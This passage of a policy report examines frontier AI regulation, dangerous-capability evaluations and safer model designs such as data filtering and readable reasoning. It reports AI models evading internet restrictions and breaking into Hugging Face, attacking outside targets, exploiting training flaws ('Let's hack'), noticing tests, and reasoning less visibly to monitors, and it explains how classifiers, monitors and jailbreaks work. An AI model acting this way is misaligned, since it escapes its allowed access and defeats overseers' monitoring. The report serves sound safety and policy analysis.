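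| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Limit on risk? | Only the company's own promises | Only the company's own promises | Only the company's own promises | Yes, a general duty to mitigate |

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. The comparison is fair for the paperwork the laws require, but no state has a general power to take a dangerous model off the market, and the European fines are much larger.

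### Evaluations and incidents

An evaluation shows what a model could do, while an incident report records something that has already happened. An evaluation is closer to inspecting the storage tank at Bhopal before the leak than to adding up a chemical plant's releases for the year.

The state laws require reports on both, but they define incidents narrowly. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and copied patients' records, but nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer, the company would probably not have to report it under these laws. Yet Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers list unauthorised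 access to outside databases among the problems that have become real in the past year. The European code covers more, including serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property or fundamental rights.

The public will learn little from the state reports. The laws exempt them from freedom-of-information requests, and the states will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California. Outsiders can't use these totals to compare companies, as with the proposed American survey of data centres. The evaluation summaries name the company, so they are more likely than the state reports to affect design through publicity.

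### What Washington asks for

No federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous-capability evaluations. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The review gives the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

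It has not been entirely voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. If that is right, the United States already has a limit but no published standard that engineers could design for.

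On 29 September the White House also got companies to sign a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December the administration said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That deadline is a year before Illinois requires auditors. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

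Congress spent the summer on bills that were mainly about reporting. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws that regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the block on state laws would make it do more harm than good. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced one part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act resembled the Illinois law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared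 Committee this Summer*).

The bills now under discussion go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest proposal and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

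### How likely is a limit?

AI developers have better reason to expect a limit than American factories had in 2009, because the government has already kept models off the market. Another reason is the remarkable political shift that Bullock describes in Washington after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organisations in urging the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, arguing that transparency alone would not be enough. Democrats, who sponsor most of the stronger bills, take control of both houses of Congress in January.

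Anthropic also seems to expect legislation, since it drafted a federal bill and had been circulating it to lawmakers before Politico published the draft in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today.

None of this makes a statutory limit certain. The 2009 climate bill failed even after passing the House, and none of the three AI bills has passed either chamber. To become law, a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. In September, senators saw no prospect of progress even on simpler proposals, such as an AI "kill switch" bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will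 introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. California and New York also both weakened their bills, which makes strict rules seem less likely. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its measures would not start until January 2029, several generations of models from now.

Developers also have to guess what a limit would apply to. A cement company that expected a carbon price in 2009 knew it would pay per tonne emitted, so it could compare kilns by their emissions. An AI company that expects to need approval before release has a reason to build models that do well in the government's evaluations. If it expects to be liable for what its agents do, it has more reason to restrict what those agents can access. A cap on training computation would reward getting more capability from each operation.

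## Have AI evaluation results changed how systems are built?

When evaluations have revealed a dangerous capability, AI developers have mostly added safeguards around the model. They have also changed how they train models, most clearly in 2026, but in the best-documented cases they left the capability in place. For dangers that outside testers found, the public record usually shows no response.

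### What companies do with outsiders' findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues made the broadest count of evaluation findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

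The researchers then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a hazard that might count as credible under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to describe it publicly and link it to the finding. By that standard, 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent, had no response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

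The requirement that companies credit the finding probably makes them look less responsive than they are. Suppose an outside team gets a chatbot to give instructions for growing a virus, and the company retrains its filter the next day. If the company announces only "improved safety", the finding still counts as one of the 154. Companies sometimes have good reason to say little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) leaves out details of some attacks and their fixes to avoid helping future attackers. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) If companies had quietly acted on half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57 percent instead of 14.

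A documented response may also fail to solve the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, but Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version.

The more important limitation for the question of design is that new filters and new training methods both count as responses. At most 25 of the 179 findings led to a documented design change, and the real number is probably smaller.

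Developers may pay more attention to their own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had run 68 percent of them internally. Developers have also promised in their safety frameworks to add protections when a model reaches certain thresholds, so they are most likely to respond to their own results.

### Two biology warnings in 2025

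Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for significantly helping people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some related tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

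The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into forbidden, borderline and harmless, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples it generated of each. It also monitored conversations afterwards and paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. Vetted users could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

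Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without any filter. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled a terabyte, copying them at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, which would give Anthropic time to notice.

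All of these are added controls. Anthropic already trained earlier models to refuse dangerous requests, and it listed no new training of Claude itself among the measures. Before the release, it had tested the classifiers on an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It also said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. A developer can't test a source change on an older model or remove it later, because the change is part of the model.

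OpenAI faced a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it could. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed practical help with research that could be used for good or harm. It then added a monitor in which a fast classifier picks out material about biology and a slower reasoning model checks whether users may see it. OpenAI also banned accounts that sought help with biological threats, and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

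Refusal training is a source change because it alters the model. But the change is shallow, since the model still has the dangerous knowledge and a jailbreak may bring it out.

OpenAI published test results for each layer, which give a rough idea of how much each contributed. On difficult prompts written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent gave a safe answer 87.9 percent of the time without help from the monitors. An earlier model, o4-mini, managed 77.9 percent. Unsafe answers therefore fell from 22.1 percent to 12.1, a cut of about 45 percent. In separate tests, the first stage of the monitor caught 96.0 percent of biology content, and the second caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous material in a set of hard examples. If the layers failed independently, the share of unsafe answers that reached the user would be

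0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percent. On these figures, the monitors would stop about 80 percent of the unsafe answers that remained after training. The true share is probably lower, because a prompt that fools the model may well fool the monitor too. The monitor also blocked harmless material. In the hard examples, about 35 percent of what the second stage flagged was safe.

### A cyber warning in 2026

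On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level for cyberattack capability in its framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found and used two unreported flaws during a test built from 20 recently disclosed ones.

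OpenAI was also responding to an accident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how, during internal testing, other OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. The pause gave the company time for added controls and source changes, though it was neither of these itself.

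Many of the changes that followed were added controls. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal use in which the model could operate tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to outside customers, which took significant computing power. For accounts it considered risky, OpenAI combined added controls with training. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests and used account checks to decide when it should.

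Developers changed training more in the cyber case than in the biology cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes changes to the mix of text used in the first stage of training and to how the model's behaviour was graded in later stages. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The training seems to have changed Astra's behaviour beyond the examples it learned from. One evaluation measured what models did after meeting a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 percent. OpenAI wrote this evaluation after Astra's training had ended, so it could not have tuned the model to the test, whereas manufacturers could tune European washing machines to their energy test.

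Outside testers got less reassuring results. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research had three days for its tests. In about half of the tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that someone might be testing it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

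It is also hard to know how much of the new training was a response to the Critical rating. OpenAI calls Astra's better behaviour the culmination of several long-running projects, so some of the work must have begun before the company knew how dangerous the model was.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found and disclosed that Astra's written reasoning revealed less than earlier models' did, and that Astra could do more without writing any reasoning. The company released Astra without fixing the problem, because the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. OpenAI is still investigating the cause and whether it can reverse the change in later models.

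| Model | Warning | Added controls | Source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Might help make weapons, including biological ones | Classifiers, monitoring, exemptions for vetted users, weight security | None listed |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Might help a novice cause biological harm | Two-stage monitor, account bans, planned access for vetted users | New refusal training |
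| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Can break into many well-protected systems | Encryption, monitoring, staged access, account checks | New refusal training, changes to training data and grading |

### Why added controls dominate

Added controls, such as classifiers, are quicker to change than the data used in the first stage of training. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of learning of a new jailbreak, while a change to that data helps only the next model trained from scratch. Classifiers can also be fairly cheap to run. Anthropic expected only a moderate increase in computing, but monitoring Astra was not cheap.

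Evaluations also come late, because testers cannot measure a model's dangerous abilities until it has them. By then the developer has chosen the data and paid for much of the training. Outside testers usually start even later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they have largely tested models through external interfaces before release, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) adds that testing at this stage is sometimes very rushed. After a bad result in the last week, a developer can still change a filter or the launch date, but can hardly change the training data.

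But lateness cannot be the whole explanation, because both companies anticipated the biology thresholds. Anthropic began preparing after it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI had worked on biological risks for more than a year before it launched ChatGPT agent. They used much of that time to develop better controls.

A stronger reason is probably that the dangerous capability is also valuable. In all three cases the company offered or planned wider access for vetted customers, such as biologists or people who defend computer networks. It could not do this if it had removed the capability in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms with different safeguards. Fable, the general version, has extra protections that block some work in biology and cybersecurity.

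Safety frameworks reinforce the habit. The standard Anthropic applied to Opus 4 covers protections against misuse and theft, and a company can meet it without redesigning the model. Frameworks can also leave companies considerable discretion about when to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

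Limiting access to a model may only give others time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners so that the software industry could prepare for its hacking abilities (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic later said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A safer design at one company would not prevent other companies from developing such models either.

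### Is it too early to expect new designs?

Three years of evaluations may be long enough to judge, because AI developers replace their models much faster than carmakers do. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 through Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1. It had several chances to respond to evaluation results with a different design, but at the end of that period it still used safeguards to separate the general version of a model from the more capable one.

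The objection is more convincing for research that takes longer than one generation of models. Evaluations may already have changed the direction of some research, since both companies have worked on better classifiers and OpenAI has put more work into training models to resist jailbreaks. That work makes models harder to misuse, but they still have the dangerous skill.

It is too early to judge the legal duties. Both biology cases came before the European and Californian rules applied, and the Belfer Center count ends in August 2026, when European enforcement began, so nearly all of this evidence comes from voluntary tests by companies and outsiders. Astra, the one case from after the laws took effect, has the most source changes, which might be a sign that the duties are starting to work.

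The Hugging Face break-in is at least as good an explanation. It led OpenAI to pause training, strengthen its alignment training and write new tests of whether models stay within their instructions. Yet Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules did not require an independent investigation. The lessons came from limited, voluntary inquiries.

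## Would reports of dangerous capabilities reward safer designs?

A report of dangerous-capability evaluations would probably reward some safer designs and miss others. Leaving hazardous material out of a model's training data should lower the model's score. Keeping its reasoning in readable text would not, because that helps people catch misbehaviour without making the model less capable. A system that predicts and explains but does not act could score high on knowledge and low on tasks it has to carry out alone. Developers also need a reason to want a low score, and customers often pay for the capability that makes a model dangerous.

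### Leaving hazardous material out

A language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the collection before pretraining starts, so it is a source change despite its name.

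O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology on models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology and flagged every document in the training data that contained enough of them. In the strictest version, they deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent in a short final part. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to judge the flagged documents in the final part and deleted only about half of them.

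The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of hazardous biology. They also resisted attempts to put that knowledge back fairly well, more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter without the developer being able to monitor them.

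Filtering needs little computing. The classifier used 0.83 percent as much computing as the training did, which would be about $830,000 on a $100 million training run. The share should be smaller for larger models, because checking a document takes the same amount of computing whatever the size of the model later trained on it.

Later studies have made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have real dangerous skills. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was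 only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, which made that knowledge more than 20 times harder to regain than filtering alone did. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine hazardous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can then delete. This worked better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, which is inevitable in a collection the size of the internet.

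Filtering has limits, though. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it with the question. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a model might work out dangerous things from harmless text, and that filtering might fail where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in hacking and network defence.

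Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data for safety. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained without many viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Practice is less clear for general-purpose models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a more recent general-purpose model, describes filters for personal data and explicit content and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)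 still treats shared filters for weapons-related text as a subject for research.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its network, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next pass (Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). These written steps are called a chain of thought.

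The reasoning steps that a model writes out give developers an unusual opportunity to monitor it, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper's many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On a hard enough task, a model of the usual design has to use this text as its working memory, and people can normally understand it. On easier tasks the model may not need to write out its reasoning, but it often does. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written remarks such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can look for such remarks and block the action or alert a person.

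There is some practical evidence that monitoring a model's chain of thought works. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring would probably have caught its models' break-in at Hugging Face if the system had been running. But Korbak and colleagues warn that some reasoning may not appear in the text, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

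Readable reasoning may also be expensive. In a "looped transformer", the network feeds intermediate results back through some of its own layers without writing them down. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. If those savings held for frontier models, a developer that kept all the reasoning in text would need between

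1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

times as much computing for the same performance. The true penalty could be much smaller. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that models that reason in hidden internal states take far fewer steps but still do worse on tasks than models that write their reasoning out. Hidden reasoning has another commercial attraction, because rivals cannot copy steps that a model never writes.

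By late 2026 the leading developers were all reporting difficulties monitoring their models. Besides OpenAI's admission about Astra, Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses loops in part of its network. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

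Unwritten reasoning can also improve without loops. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at it as their pretraining loss falls, and draganover (2026) documents the same link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. This may be avoidable, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can make reasoning more informative by training for it. But the paper has not yet shown that the gains last through further training.

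### Predicting without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues propose a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but have no goals of its own. They suggest using it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build smarter AI safely.

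LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals.

Even a system that only answers questions can acquire something like a goal, because its answers can change what happens. Suppose a bank's customers trust an AI system and ask it whether the bank will fail. If it says yes, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Training that rewards the system when its predictions come true would teach it to say yes. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that does not depend on interacting with the real world. Developers could also restrict the system to hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer.

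The case for the design is still mostly theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case in July. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), argues that suitable training would make the system accurate, then derives a limit on the risk of harm from a predictor whose answers do not depend on their consequences. The argument relies on engineering assumptions, and the paper discusses what a concrete design would require. Filtering has experimental support, but only on small models.

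The main drawback is losing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model's ability to fill in online forms, update customer records and install software. A Scientist AI could explain how to do these things, but a person would have to do them. Someone could also connect it to software that carried out whatever it recommended, and the combination would be an agent.

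Using a Scientist AI to check other systems would avoid most of the commercial cost. A company could keep selling its agent and have the Scientist AI estimate whether each proposed action would do harm. But this would add a control around the agent without changing the agent itself.

### What the scores would show

The table gives the likely result of testing each design, compared with an ordinary model of similar general ability.

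| Design | Why it is safer | Score on hazardous knowledge | Score on autonomous tasks | Would a capability report show the advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous data left out | The model lacks the knowledge | Lower | Much the same, unless the task needs the missing knowledge | Yes, if the test really measures knowledge |
| Readable reasoning | People can catch misbehaviour | The same | The same | No |
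| Prediction without action | The system has no goals and does not act by itself | Possibly high | Low, if testers use it as designed | In part |

Even the advantage of filtering could disappear in a poor test. O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology with four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 percent. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Their unfiltered model scored only a little over 50 percent, so a model that knew no biology could have come within a few points of it. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and add a second test that did not list the options. A developer that reported the original score might have shown little benefit from filtering.

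Testers also have to decide which version of a model to test. To measure Astra's skill at building cyberattacks, OpenAI tested it without the safeguards that ordinary users face. Only a change to the model itself, not a classifier around it, can lower the score in a test like that. If testers used the finished product instead, a filtered model and an ordinary model with a good classifier might get the same low score. Readers of the report then couldn't tell a change at the source from an added control, as with the metal-fittings factory.

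Capability reports would be even less likely to reward readable reasoning, because its benefit comes after a model starts to misbehave. Suppose two models can each complete 40 of 100 simulated break-ins. A monitor catches 95 percent of the first model's break-ins because it can read that model's reasoning, but only 60 percent of the second's. The monitor would miss two break-ins by the first model and 16 by the second, but a capability report would give both models a score of 40.

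Developers could report on oversight separately, as Korbak and colleagues asked them to in a 2025 paper. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI published such results for Astra in a different part of the system card from its cyber scores.

Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for such reports. The first is whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's architecture. The others are how easily people can follow the reasoning, whether it matches the computation the model performed, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the actions. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, although each indicator appeared in at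 least one company's reports. The companies also use their own private tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the results.

Publication alone may not be enough to reward safer designs. Davies and Bearman note that Astra's results brought OpenAI considerable criticism, including from a US senator, but the company released the model anyway. OpenAI has pledged not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond an unspecified limit without new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

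Whether a report favored a Scientist AI would depend on how it combined the scores. Suppose the system scored 90 out of 100 on hazardous knowledge and 10 on autonomous tasks, while an agent scored 90 and 85. A report that listed both scores would show a large difference, but one that gave only the higher score would rate the two systems as equally dangerous. The equal rating might be fair if the main worry were a person asking for help with a weapon, since a clear explanation could be all that person needed. Developers could leave hazardous material out of a Scientist AI's training data, which would lower its knowledge score as well.

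### When customers pay for the danger

Greenhouse gases are a by-product. A cement works that emitted half as much carbon dioxide could sell the same cement to the same customers. But a dangerous capability is often part of what an AI company sells. In this respect, a dangerous-capability score is more like a car's horsepower than its emissions. Horsepower also makes a car more dangerous, yet carmakers are happy to publish it, and there is little reason to expect that publishing it will make them build slower cars.

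On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, the cyber test results serve as both a warning and an advertisement. The opening paragraph gives Astra's scores of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and 98 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Further down, a table compares Astra's cyber scores with those of its predecessor and of Anthropic's models, in the same format as the tables for coding and office work. The page also gives Astra's Critical rating.

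A bank that tests its own network for weaknesses needs an AI model that can find them. A developer that filtered hacking out of its training data would lower its model's reported hacking score and lose the bank's business. Buyers like this bank pay extra for a higher score, unlike those in the economic model by Aghion and colleagues, who pay extra for the less harmful product.

Benchmarking could also encourage AI companies to make their models more dangerous. American factories seem to have copied rivals with lower emissions, but an AI company that sees a rival score 100 percent on a cyber test has a commercial reason to match it.

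A high score does have drawbacks for a developer, such as the extra monitoring and the restrictions on advanced cyber work that followed Astra's rating. But OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions within weeks through Daybreak, a programme for defenders, so it delayed some sales without giving them up.

The effect of publishing a score depends on whether it adds more to sales or to costs. If a strong cyber score brings in $50 million of new business and costs $20 million in safeguards, delays and lost customers, the developer is $30 million better off with the more dangerous model. If a high score on weapons knowledge costs the same $20 million but brings in only $1 million, the developer is $19 million better off with a model that lacks that knowledge. A report could then encourage developers to filter the knowledge out, even with no limit in force.

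Autonomous research resembles the cyber case. A model that can run experiments and write code for days without help could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to check it, but laboratories and software companies want to buy such a model. AI developers want one too, because it could help them build their next model. A Scientist AI's low score for autonomous work would probably look like a weakness on a launch page.

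Knowledge of biological and chemical weapons is different, because few customers need it. OpenAI's launch page includes scores for genetics, medicinal chemistry and health advice, but its tables of results have none for weapons knowledge. A law firm or games studio would hardly notice if a model knew nothing about making a virus more infectious. The evidence for filtering is also strongest in this field, so a published capability score has the best chance of favouring a safer design here.

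The separation is incomplete because vaccine researchers need some of the same virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model for everyone and give trusted users access to a separate library of sensitive documents. Malicious users could exploit the model's ability to use information they supply, but the same ability would let the company keep its customers in biology. The company would have two scores to report, a low one without the library and a higher one with it.

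## Could the wrong AI measure push developers towards riskier methods?

A measure that covers only one stage of training could push developers to do more in another. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist wanted to base shared limits partly on loss. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that such limits would make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous way to make a model capable. The figures in the argument come from real models, but all claims about the effects of a loss limit are forecasts because no developer has adopted one.

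### Two stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Its loss is its average surprise on text that it has not seen:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the next token a 40 percent chance has a loss of 0.92, and one that always gives it 48 percent has a loss of 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so a loss of 0.92 gives a perplexity of 2.5, as if the model were guessing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

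In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a checker marks the results. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns something from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a pass or fail. The method is still worth the expense because it teaches a model to complete tasks, which customers pay for.

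Developers measure loss on the pretrained model, so nothing that a model gains from reinforcement learning shows up in the figure.

### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a start, although they help competitors judge the company's progress. OpenAI reports L, which it calls log-perplexity, for a sample of its own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). An unreleased model from November 2026 scored 0.732, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

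Most of that fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki's case for the measure is that it summarises a model's general ability in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, does not reach a ceiling. A drop in loss may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

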